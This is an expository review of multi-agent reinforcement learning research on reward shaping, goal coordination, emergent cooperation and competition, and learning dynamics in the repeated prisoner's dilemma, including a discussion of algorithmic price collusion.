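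Ma and colleagues also tried hand-crafted dense rewards, expecting them to show the best achievable performance. On the three-target task, these scored only 76, about half the sparse reward's score. In a game where agents had to keep opponents away from a target, the hand-crafted reward scored 59, compared with 19 for the best version of ELIGN. These results support the complaint that shaped rewards are unreliable, because the same approach greatly improved performance in one game and reduced it in another.

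ICRL's self-supervised signal is tied to the goal, while ELIGN's measures predictability, which can conflict with the task. ICRL's critic learns which actions lead to the goal, and the implicit reward that Bastankhah and colleagues derived for a single agent also measures resemblance to that goal. Under ELIGN, an agent that stands still in an empty corner is easy to predict, so with a large enough $\beta$ it could receive more reward by staying there than by helping.

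Later work tries to rule out such conflicts. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert added rewards of this general kind into potential-based ones, so that they can guide learning without changing which policies are best. *ARMS* (2026), which shapes rewards automatically for teams with sparse rewards, relies on a different condition. In deterministic environments, a new reward preserves the equilibria if it ranks each agent's possible trajectories in the same order as the original reward, whatever fixed policies the other agents follow.

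## How shared and conflicting goals lead to cooperation or competition

In the ICRL experiments, a designer gives every agent in a team the same goal. Agents' goals can also overlap only partly, or conflict. Researchers have studied these cases using both goal-conditioned agents and ordinary reward-maximising agents, which receive observations and a reward but no goal. Unlike ICRL's agents, the goal-conditioned agents in those studies learned at least partly from rewards.

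### Agents that choose their own goals

Researchers call an agent autotelic if it sets its own goals and practises reaching them. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2023) put two such agents in a room with six landmarks on its walls. Each goal is to reach either one landmark, which an agent can do alone, or a pair, which requires an agent at each. This gives 6 individual goals and 15 cooperative ones.

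The two agents are goal-conditioned and learn with PPO. Before every training episode, each draws a goal at random without knowing the other's. An agent earns a reward of 1 for achieving a cooperative goal and 0.5 for an individual one. In the tests, both agents get the same goal.

When the agents draw goals at random and one gets landmarks 1 and 4, the other gets the same pair in only one of 21 episodes on average. Ten of the other goals include neither landmark, so the first agent can succeed only if the other goes to 1 or 4 by mistake. The remaining ten include one of the two landmarks, so success is possible, but it may depend on which landmark the other agent heads for.

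Over 20 runs, agents that chose their goals independently scored 0.828 ± 0.044 in the tests, while agents that always trained on the same goal as each other scored 0.917. Agents given the same goal in only half of the training episodes did nearly as well, scoring 0.913.

Choosing goals independently could hurt agents' performance for two reasons. Agents get less practice at cooperative goals, and the practice they get is confusing, because an agent that fails can't tell whether it played badly or the other agent's goal made success impossible. Nisioti and colleagues tried to separate the two by showing each agent both goals. The agents learned to expect little reward from incompatible pairs of goals, but their test scores did not improve. The researchers conclude that the lack of practice is the cause.

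That is plausible, but the test is confounded because a policy that receives two goals also has more to learn. When only the critic received both goals, the agents did better, though still not as well as agents with matching goals.

The number of possible goals also matters. With three landmarks there are only six goals, and just one of them has no landmark in common with a given pair. Independent agents eventually did about as well there as agents with matching goals. (The main text also says that the differences were more pronounced in this smaller room, but the appendix says they were less pronounced, which fits the rest of the argument.)

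### Matching goals through messages

Before each episode, the agents play what Nisioti and colleagues call the Goal-coordination game to match their goals without a supervisor. Each agent has a table with a row for every goal and a column for each of 30 messages. Each entry is the agent's estimate of its reward for pursuing that goal in an episode with that message.

The program picks one agent at random to lead. The leader draws a goal and sends a message, favouring messages with high entries in that goal's row. The follower then picks a goal, favouring those with high entries in that message's column. After a batch of episodes, each agent moves the entries it used a tenth of the way towards the average reward it received.

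The messages mean nothing at first, because every entry is zero. Suppose both agents happen to pursue the same cooperative goal after message 7, and they succeed. The entry for that goal and message rises from 0 to 0.1 in both tables. The agents choose with probabilities proportional to $e^{30x}$, where $x$ is the entry, so an entry of 0.1 has about 20 times the weight of a zero entry. The next time the leader draws this goal, it sends message 7 with 41% probability, up from 3%. The follower responds to the message with the same goal 50% of the time, up from 5%. Each further success raises both probabilities.

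Each agent updates its table using only its own reward and never sees the other's goal, actions or reward. Agents using the game scored 0.914 ± 0.004 in the tests, about 10% more than independent agents and almost as much as agents that always had matching goals. They learned more slowly at first because they had to work out the messages and how to reach the goals at the same time. With only 21 messages, one for each goal, some goals never matched because an early mistake could use up a message that another goal needed.

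Two agents with the same cooperative goal still have to decide which landmark each will go to. Agents that had always trained on the same goal mostly solved this with fixed roles. For a given pair of landmarks, each agent went to its preferred one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for independent agents.

The agents sometimes used the messages to choose different goals. In one version, a cooperative goal earned a reward of 1 and an individual goal earned 0.25. When the leader signalled that it was going to landmark 6 alone, the follower sometimes chose the cooperative goal of landmarks 2 and 6 and went to 2. The follower then earned the larger reward, and the leader still got its own. Nisioti and colleagues call this the "risky follower" and compare it to buying pasta sauce after a housemate promises to buy pasta. The agents matched their goals only when doing so increased their own rewards,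 and the learning rule would also have rewarded a follower for using the message in a way that reduced the leader's reward.

### Deciding whether to cooperate

An agent that can't change its goal to match another agent's may instead have to work out whether their goals are compatible. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies this problem in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to work with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. Most research on ad hoc teamwork assumes that all the agents share a goal.

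The goals worth pursuing are

$$G_{\text{own}} \cap (G_{\text{team}} \cup G_{\text{alone}})$$

$G_{\text{own}}$ contains the goals that reward the learning agent, $G_{\text{team}}$ those that reward at least one teammate, and $G_{\text{alone}}$ those that one agent can achieve alone. Suppose an agent wants apples and oranges, its teammate wants only oranges, and picking large fruit takes two agents. The agent then benefits from pursuing large oranges and small fruit of either kind, but not large apples, because its teammate has no reason to help pick them.

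The GRILL method separates choosing a goal from reaching it. It first trains two networks on recordings of other agents that follow hand-written rules. One network compresses each stretch of behaviour into a goal label, and the other learns to predict the actions from the label and the observations. The second network is then a goal-conditioned policy, trained by imitation without rewards. A separate policy learns with PPO which goal to give it, using ordinary rewards.

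Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested GRILL with one teammate on two grid-world tasks, training it 20 times on each. In cooperative reaching, a corner gives a reward of 1 if both agents go there and the learning agent wants that corner. The centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. In level-based foraging, the agents collect three kinds of fruit, some of which need both agents. The learning agent also sees a noisy signal of what its teammate wants.

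GRILL earned more reward than plain PPO and two methods that model the teammate, whether the two agents shared all, some or none of their goals. In cooperative reaching, however, all the methods did about equally well when the agents shared at least some goals, and much worse when they shared none. With no shared goals, the agent should always go to the centre, but the PPO agent did so less than 30% of the time.

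The payoffs may partly explain these mistakes. The centre gives a certain reward of 0.2, while a corner gives 1 if the teammate goes there too. An agent that doesn't know its teammate's goal should therefore head for a corner whenever the chance of being joined is above 20%. It loses only 0.2 if it tries to cooperate and fails, but 0.8 if it misses a chance to cooperate. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since all the methods also cooperated too little when the goals did overlap.

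The methods differed more clearly in Foraging. GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, however much the goals overlapped, and never went for fruit that was worth nothing to it, as the other methods often did. But it was slightly worse than the others at taking chances to cooperate, so its higher returns came mainly from avoiding useless goals.

A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's actions. It earned 5.5% more than GRILL in foraging when the signal of the teammate's goals had a variance of 0.05, 95.2% more when the variance was 1, and 142.6% more when there was no signal. If the signal is 1 for a wanted fruit and 0 for an unwanted one, a single reading misclassifies the fruit about 1% of the time when the variance is 0.05 and 31% of the time when it is 1. Watching what a teammate does is most useful when its goals are otherwise hard to see, though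 part of the growing gap comes from GRILL getting worse as it loses information about those goals.

### Changing one reward in Pong

Earlier experiments moved agents between competition and cooperation by changing their rewards. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two independent agents to play the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Each agent was an ordinary reward-maximiser that learned a Q-function from the screen images.

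A player always lost 1 point for missing the ball. The researchers varied only $\rho$, the reward for getting the ball past the other player, from +1 to −1. At +1, one player's gain is the other's loss. At 0, each player is penalized for its own misses but unaffected by the other's. At −1, both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so they have a common interest in keeping it in play.

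With $\rho = 1$, the agents learned to score and served quickly after each point. With $\rho = -1$, they learned to keep rallies going and mostly hit the ball straight across, avoiding the walls. In some rallies, both moved to the top edge and passed the ball back and forth along it. A paddle at the edge could move in only one direction, so the occasional random actions did less harm. Tampuu and colleagues describe a progression between the two styles at intermediate values of $\rho$.

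The cooperative agents also learned to delay serving. The reward was meant to encourage long rallies, but it only penalised lost balls, and the agents couldn't lose a ball until one of them served.

### Cooperation within rival teams

In hide-and-seek, players have the same interests as their teammates and opposed interests to the other team. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite reward. For the first 40% of an episode, no one gets a reward and the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

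The agents were ordinary reward-maximisers trained with PPO. Each acted on its own observations, but its critic saw the whole world during training. The teams went through six strategies, each a response to the one before:

| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
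| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The agents received no reward for using boxes or ramps, but hiders still learned to divide up the work, often with each bringing its own box to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more, so the gains were much smaller than the increases in team size.

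Agents also get −10 if they stray too far outside an 18-metre square, so the reward isn't purely about hiding and seeking. Baker and colleagues added this penalty to keep behaviour within a reasonable space, and report that hiders could exploit the environment by running away behind boxes. The penalty doesn't teach agents to build shelters, so their tool use still counts as unprompted. But it rules out an easier solution that might have made shelters unnecessary, so the claim that the agents learned from the game's objective alone needs qualifying.

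A related game gives some evidence about such penalties. Seekers earned points by collecting food, hiders lost the same number, and a small penalty discouraged hiders from going near the walls. During the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Without the penalty, the hiders learned the trapping strategy in half the training time, and one hider stayed inside the trap. In this game, the penalty affected the speed and details of learning but not the basic strategy.

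The sequence of strategies also depended on the environment. All six strategies appeared when the numbers of agents and boxes, the starting positions and the walls were random, but only two appeared with a single hider and seeker, fixed starting positions and no walls. Rivalry between teams can encourage cooperation within them but doesn't guarantee it.

### Agents that play many games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) tested agents on hide-and-seek, a game they had never trained on. The agents play in XLand, a simulated 3D world with games for up to three players. Each player has a goal made of simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen.

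XLand agents are goal-conditioned, but they learn from rewards. A player gets a reward of 1 at each step when its goal holds and 0 otherwise, so its return is proportional to the goal's discounted occupancy within a 900-step time limit. The agents play competitive games, cooperative games and mixtures of the two, and training keeps adjusting which games they get.

The trained agents scored in every test game that humans could solve. They did well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having practised either. Stooke and colleagues also report signs that cooperation increased with training. This shows that one goal-conditioned policy can handle both rivals and partners, although each agent sees only its own goal and must infer the others' goals from their actions.

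The inference was sometimes crude. If another player was holding an object related to the agent's goal, the agent would remove that player from the game for a few seconds, even if the player was about to help. Taylor-Davies and colleagues later studied hidden goals in much simpler worlds, where this kind of mistake is easier to measure.

Even identical goals can conflict. In one XLand example, two players each have the goal of holding a purple or a yellow sphere. Both can succeed if there is one sphere of each color, but they would have to compete if the yellow sphere were missing.

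### How scarcity creates rivalry

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of scarcity directly. The Pong experiment had changed what players earned for the same event. In the game Gathering, an apple is always worth 1 point, and Leibo and colleagues instead varied how quickly eaten apples grew back.

Two players collect apples on a grid. Each can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting someone earns no reward. The players learn independently and maximise ordinary rewards, so their only reason to fire is to get more apples.

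Suppose two players can each collect one apple every 5 steps. If two apples grow every 5 steps, both players can collect at full speed, and removing one doesn't help the other. If only one apple grows every 5 steps, each player gets half the apples. Shooting the other player to remove them for 50 steps then gives the shooter 10 apples instead of 5. This is worthwhile if the shooter misses fewer than 5 apples while aiming, and doubling the removal time doubles the number of extra apples.

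The agents learned to behave much as this reasoning predicts. After 40 million steps, they fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed a player for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

Leibo and colleagues then treated the peaceful policies as cooperation and the aggressive ones as defection, and played them against each other to measure the payoffs. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual aggression was better for a player than being peaceful against an aggressive opponent, because two aggressive players took turns removing each other and each got some time alone with the apples.

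In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey. When a wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was higher or the distance was greater. The rewards didn't specify how to cooperate, and the wolves did so in different ways. Sometimes they found each other first and then hunted as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

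### Patience and network size

Behaviour depended on the agents' discount factor as well as the environment. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives future rewards more weight, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of firing comes later, when the shooter has the apples to itself. An apple 20 steps away is worth 0.82 of an immediate one with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.12 with $\gamma = 0.9$, so an agent with the lower discount factor gains little by spending time aiming. When apples were very plentiful, even agents with a high discount factor did not become aggressive.

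Patience can also support cooperation, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players who care about the future have reason to fear retaliation. The effect of patience therefore depends on which behaviour brings the delayed benefit. By that reasoning, patient wolves should have been more willing to wait for a partner, but they hunted alone more often. Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation only for Gathering.

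Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games. In Gathering, the extra experience seems to have helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim. In Wolfpack, it gave them more chances to learn to hunt together.

Larger networks, however, led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that a larger network makes it easier to learn the more difficult behaviour in each game. In Gathering, that behaviour is defection, because hitting the other player as they move takes more skill than picking apples, which requires little attention to the other player. In Wolfpack, it is cooperation, because coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone.

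The comparison covers only two network sizes and two games, so it can't establish a general rule. It does rule out the idea that more capable learners always cooperate more, or always less. Both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, so one could not tell from the payoff table alone that a larger network increases cooperation in one game and decreases it in the other.

### Goals for mixed-motive games

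These results came from reward-maximising agents, but the argument about scarcity should also apply to goal-conditioned ones, because it depends only on whether one agent's success interferes with another's. The effects of learning are harder to carry over, since different behaviours may be easy or hard to learn with a contrastive critic.

Nimonkar and colleagues suggest the goal of setting the payoff to $K$ for both Coin Game and STORM, a grid-world version of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Both games have mixed motives, but the researchers report no runs on either.

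Their suggestion doesn't specify whose payoff the goal refers to. If the goal mapping returned the team's total, the players would have a common interest, as they did under Guo and colleagues' common reward. If it returned each player's own payoff, the dilemma would remain. The critic would then also need a separate outcome label for each player instead of ICRL's usual team-level label.

The choice of $K$ could also matter. If $K$ is very large, no player may ever reach it, and the single-agent experiments with unreachable goals gave mixed results. A test of ICRL on Coin Game would need to compare an achievable payoff with an impossible one, because a failure to cooperate could otherwise result from poor exploration.

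## Which outcome learners reach when cooperation and defection are both stable

Two agents with the same payoffs and learning algorithm can end one training run cooperating and the next defecting. This can happen in any game with more than one equilibrium, because training may settle at any of them. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is small enough that they can sometimes calculate where learning will end. The agents in these studies maximise ordinary rewards and are not goal-conditioned.

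### When cooperation is stable

Two strategies are enough to show the problem: always-defect, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the co-player defects and then defects forever.

Joint defection is an equilibrium however much the players care about the future, but two grim trigger players are in equilibrium only if they are patient enough. A player that keeps cooperating earns $R$ in every round, which is worth $R/(1-\gamma)$ in total. One that defects earns $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

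$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \gamma \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

For the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the threshold for $\gamma$ is 2/4 = 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.4$, cooperating is worth 5 points and defecting 5.67. With $\gamma = 0.6$, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

### How much confidence cooperation requires

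Above the threshold, the better strategy depends on what the co-player does. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, describe a way to measure this. Suppose a player believes that its co-player uses grim trigger with probability $p$ and otherwise always defects. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the player's total payoffs are:

| | Co-player uses grim trigger | Co-player always defects |
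|---|---|---|
| **Player uses grim trigger** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **Player always defects** | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Choosing grim trigger gains 1 point if the co-player has chosen it too and loses 1 point if not, so it is the better choice when $p$, the player's belief that the co-player has chosen it, is above 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the gain rises to 4 points (12 against 8) while the loss is still 1 (3 against 4), so grim trigger is better when $p$ is above 0.2. In general, if the gain is $a$ and the loss is $d$, grim trigger is better when $p$ is above $d/(a+d)$.

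Economists call the beliefs below this threshold the "basin of attraction" of always-defect. In research on learning, the same term means the set of starting points from which an algorithm ends at a given outcome. The belief threshold depends only on the payoffs and the discount factor, and it applies to a player who reasons about the other's intentions. A simple learner has no such beliefs, and both its initial value estimates and its rule for changing them affect which outcome it reaches.

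### Three regimes

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates learning basins for a version of the game in which each agent remembers only whether both players cooperated in the last round. Such an agent has four possible strategies: always defect, always cooperate, cooperate only after joint cooperation (grim trigger), or do the reverse, which the paper calls anti-grim trigger. The agents also keep exploring, so a share $\epsilon$ of their moves are random. This makes grim trigger more forgiving than the classic version, because cooperation restarts if both players happen to cooperate in the same round.

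Each agent stores its Q-values in a table and usually takes the action with the higher one. Both agents play a long batch of rounds without changing strategy, and each works out what the actions are worth against the other's current strategy. Each then moves its stored values a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new ones. With $\alpha = 1$ it replaces them completely. (Agents also skip some updates at random, which stops them from endlessly switching at the same time.)

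Two critical values of $\gamma$ divide the game into three regimes. Below the lower one, only joint defection is stable. Between them, both joint defection and joint grim trigger are stable. Above the upper one, only joint defection is stable again. (The paper's list of contributions describes this last regime as one of unique cooperation, but its Proposition 14 gives defection as the only equilibrium.)

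With the usual payoffs and 10% exploration, the lower value is 0.56, and it falls to 0.5 as exploration disappears. The upper value is always above 1, so the third regime never occurs. If $R$ rises from 3 to 4, however, both outcomes are stable only when $\gamma$ is between 0.29 and 0.97. Above 0.97, defection is the only stable outcome, even though the reward for cooperation is higher. This is because a very patient player facing grim trigger does best by always cooperating, even after a defection, while it waits for the other player to cooperate by accident. But the best response to a player who always cooperates is to defect, so the pair doesn't stay at grim trigger.

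### A race between two learners

The learning rate does not affect which strategies are stable, but it can change which of them the agents reach. The simplest case is $\alpha = 1$, where agents switch immediately to their best response. There are 16 equally likely combinations of starting strategies. If both agents start with grim trigger, they stay there. In the six combinations where only one agent starts with grim trigger, both end at grim trigger half the time. The other nine combinations always lead to defection. The cooperative basin is therefore $(1 + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{2})/16$, or one quarter.

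Suppose that $\alpha$ is very small, and that one agent starts with always-defect and the other with grim trigger. Each agent's best response is to adopt the other's strategy, so both are learning to switch. If the defector switches first, both end up with grim trigger, and if the grim-trigger agent switches first, both end up defecting.

The size of the value differences decides this race. After joint cooperation, the defector would gain $a$ by cooperating with a grim trigger player, and the other agent would lose $d$ by cooperating with a defector. A larger difference pulls an agent's stored values across the switching point sooner. If the agents' initial preferences are spread evenly over the same range, the chance that they end at grim trigger is

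$$\frac{a}{2d} \;\text{ if } a \le d, \qquad 1-\frac{d}{2a} \;\text{ if } a > d$$

With the usual payoffs and almost no exploration, $a$ and $d$ are the same gain and loss that determine the belief threshold:

| $\gamma$ | Gain $a$ | Loss $d$ | Belief needed | Chance of reaching grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.69 | 22% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 88% |
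| 0.90 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 97% |

With $\alpha = 1$, the belief thresholds would stay the same, but the last column would be 50% in every row, because agents that switch immediately respond only to which action is better, not to how much better it is. Slower updating therefore helps cooperation in the bottom two rows and hurts it in the top one. With $\gamma = 0.75$, 10% exploration lowers the gain from cooperating to about 2, because accidental defections interrupt cooperation, and lowers the chance of reaching grim trigger from 88% to 74%.

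### Bounds and simulations

Martucci and colleagues prove that the cooperative basin, taken over all 16 starting combinations, is between 1/16 and 3/4 whenever both equilibria exist and agents update gradually. The lower bound comes from the one combination that is certain to end at grim trigger, in which both agents already use it. The upper bound comes from the four combinations that can never end there, in which each agent uses either always-defect or anti-grim trigger. The basin can be anywhere in this range, which includes the one quarter for immediate updates.

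The bounds are narrower for very slow updates. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.5 and S = 0, the basin is between 34% and 69% as players become very patient and exploration disappears. In that case slow updating is certain to help cooperation. But this result requires $3P + R > 2$ once payoffs are rescaled so that T = 1 and S = 0, and the usual payoffs don't meet that condition.

The simulations used two sets of payoffs and ran 2,000 pairs of learners for each combination of settings. With $\alpha = 1$, about a quarter of pairs reached grim trigger, as predicted. The formula for the race matched the results closely when $\alpha$ was small and was still fairly accurate up to about 0.5. In one setting, slower updating increased the share of starting points that led to cooperation by almost 150%, to roughly 60%. Engineers usually choose gradual updates to make training more stable, so they may unintentionally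 affect whether agents cooperate.

These simulations calculated the value of each action exactly, as if every batch were infinitely long. Real learners estimate values from limited experience, and their errors can also affect which outcome they reach.

### When noise helps

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies agents that remember both players' last moves. This memory adds a third equilibrium, in which both agents use win-stay, lose-shift. A player using this strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. An accidental defection normally leads to one round of joint defection, after which both cooperate again.

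The third equilibrium matters because the one-round-memory version of grim trigger produces very little cooperation. With 10% exploration, each agent makes an unintended move 5% of the time. Two grim trigger players then stop cooperating after about 10 rounds on average and take about 400 rounds to start again. In the long run they both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, compared with 0.25% for two players who always defect and about 82% for two who use win-stay, lose-shift. A large basin for grim trigger is therefore weak evidence that learners will spend much time cooperating.

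Win-stay, lose-shift is never stable with the usual payoffs. A defector gains 2 points and then loses 2 in the single round of punishment, and the loss counts for less because it comes later. Barfuss and Meylahn used payoffs with a weaker temptation, such as T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, where a defector gains 0.5 and then loses 1.

Without noise, at most 1 in 64 starting combinations led to win-stay, lose-shift when agents switched immediately to their best response. With slow updates and little exploration, the share rose to between 40% and 50% at best. When noise was reintroduced by having agents estimate values from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, more than 80% of pairs reached the cooperative equilibrium. Slower updating can't explain this increase, because the noisy learners had a learning rate of 0.3, and at that rate more than half of the noise-free pairs ended up always defecting.

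The likely explanation, which Barfuss and Meylahn present as a hypothesis, is that estimation errors sometimes push a pair out of an equilibrium, and that win-stay, lose-shift is the hardest equilibrium to leave. During training, the shares of pairs at always-defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share at win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Random moves help only up to a point, since cooperation was low when agents explored 30% of the time.

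If learners can leave an equilibrium, the basin they start in matters less. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study agents that never stop exploring or learning. These agents never settle permanently, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure cooperation as the share of time spent using cooperative strategies. They expect an equilibrium to last longer when its best action is much better than the alternative, because it then takes a larger error to reverse their ranking. They compare this difference for win-stay, lose-shift with the difference for always-defect to estimate which strategy will dominate. They also conjecture that for small enough learning rates the long-run shares don't depend on where the agents started.

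### Unequal and inefficient outcomes

Learners can also end up between full cooperation and full defection. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) modelled two players who each learn one probability of cooperating after the other has cooperated and another after the other has defected. Both follow the same rule, gradually changing these probabilities in whatever direction raises their own payoff.

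With the usual payoffs, some pairs reach a stable state in which one player exploits the other. In one such state, derived from the equations, the exploiter cooperates in 40% of rounds and the other player in 70%. The exploiter earns 3.12 points a round, slightly more than under full cooperation, and the exploited player earns 1.62.

The exploited player keeps cooperating because the exploiter cooperates 53% of the time after a cooperative move but only 10% of the time after a defection. The exploited player would earn 1.41 by always defecting and 1.58 by always cooperating. Its best response is to cooperate 70% of the time, which still earns it more than the 1 point from joint defection.

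Stable exploitation requires $T - R > P - S$, meaning a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The exploiter faces the more cooperative player and so has more reason to defect. The usual payoffs meet this condition, since 2 is greater than 1. If $R$ rises to 4.5, the condition fails and only full cooperation and full defection are stable.

Small differences in starting strategies can determine who exploits whom. In one series of runs with $R = 3.25$, the first player started close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other's last move. The second player started out cooperating 90% of the time after cooperation, and the researchers varied how often it cooperated after a defection:

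| Second player's starting rate after a defection | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% | Full cooperation |
| 25% | First player exploits second |
| 65% | Full cooperation |
| 70% | Second player exploits first |

No one could have predicted these results from the payoffs and the learning rule alone. But the finding may depend on letting players learn any probability of cooperating. The agents in the other models mostly take one preferred action in each situation, and all of their equilibria are symmetric.

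Even when all agents eventually cooperate, they may do so inefficiently. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models a large population in which successful strategies spread. Each agent follows a fixed sequence of moves, and paired agents restart their sequences whenever their moves differ. Stable cooperation must begin with a "hazing period" of joint defection, because otherwise an agent could defect and restart without penalty.

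With the usual payoffs and very patient agents, the hazing period must last at least two rounds. Suppose the population contains only agents that always defect and agents that cooperate after hazing. By the paper's equations, a two-round hazing period takes over if more than a third of agents start with it, and a three-round period does if more than a fifth do. Longer hazing wastes more rounds but punishes defection more, so it can spread from a smaller initial share of agents. Russell and colleagues found that these less efficient sequences have larger basins of attraction than the most efficient one.

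### Cooperation at customers' expense

Cooperation between learners can harm people outside the game. Two shops that set prices by algorithm face a situation much like the prisoner's dilemma. They earn more if both keep prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. If their algorithms learn to cooperate, customers pay more. Meylahn and Schäfer note that this kind of collusion is most likely legal under current competition law.

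The best-known evidence comes from simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. As Meylahn and Schäfer describe them, simple Q-learning algorithms that nobody had programmed to collude kept prices high and punished rivals for cutting them, much as a grim trigger player punishes defection.

Critics have raised two main objections. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in 2026 that the algorithms take implausibly long to learn to collude, according to Martucci and colleagues. Others, cited by Meylahn and Schäfer, suspect that the apparent punishments are a side effect of training. In many of these simulations the algorithms gradually stop exploring, which could leave them stuck in a high-price pattern they would otherwise have abandoned.

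Both objections have partial replies. On speed, Barfuss and Meylahn found that agents learning from batches needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, compared with a million for agents that updated after every round. For a shop that changes its prices once a day, 100,000 rounds is 274 years, but for one that changes them every minute, it is about 10 weeks. The speed objection is therefore weaker when prices change often or when firms can train their algorithms in simulation first.

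On the objection about fading exploration, Meylahn and Schäfer showed that cooperative strategies can dominate even when exploration never fades. Both replies study the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent has only two actions, so they show that fast or lasting cooperation is possible in principle, not that it happens in markets. The replies are also not independent of each other or of the critics, because Meylahn is an author of both and of the objection about speed.

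Meylahn and Schäfer's measure of cooperation is useful here because the harm to customers depends on how long prices stay high as well as how high they are. If Martucci and colleagues' results also hold for pricing, a firm could make collusion more or less likely just by changing how gradually its algorithm updates.

### What might carry over to goal-conditioned agents

Applying these results to agents that learn contrastively is an inference, because the agents in these models store only a few numbers and learn from rewards. A mixed-motive game can probably still have several stable outcomes when agents learn contrastively, since that depends more on the agents' objectives than on how they learn.

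The basins could be quite different, because they depend on the size of the value differences, and a contrastive critic's scores behave like logarithms of the chance of reaching the goal. As a rough illustration, with $\gamma = 0.75$, cooperating with a grim trigger player is worth 12 and defecting is worth 8, while cooperating with a defector is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4. In ordinary values, the gain from cooperating in the first case is four times the loss in the second, but in logarithms it is only 1.4 times the loss. The same race formula gives a 65% chance of reaching grim trigger with logarithms, instead of 88%, although the best action is the same in every situation.

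Parameter sharing would also change the starting points. If two agents use the same policy network and its inputs don't distinguish them, they always have the same strategy. A race between a defector and a grim trigger player then can't occur, and neither can stable exploitation, because both require two different strategies.

Anyone testing this would need to look at each training run separately. If half the pairs learned to cooperate fully and the other half to defect, the average payoff would be 2 points a round, even though no pair earned that amount.

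## How training partners change the strategy that appears

The range of partners an agent meets in training affects whether it learns to cooperate, as do its starting strategy and learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained self-interested agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate with each other when half of their games were against randomly generated opponents, but learned to defect when they played only other learners.

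### A mixed pool of opponents

Each game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

The learning agents are sequence models, networks that process the whole history of a game so far. They can therefore adapt to an opponent during a game without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Each learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Weis and colleagues don't tell the agent which kind of opponent it is facing. A fixed opponent is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1.

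Training against this pool doesn't obviously lead to cooperation. Suppose a fixed opponent cooperates 70% of the time after its co-player cooperates and 40% of the time after its co-player defects. Always cooperating with it earns 0.4 points a round, and always defecting earns 0.8. Always cooperating earns more only if the opponent responds strongly to cooperation, and in a long game this is true of only about 7% of random opponents.

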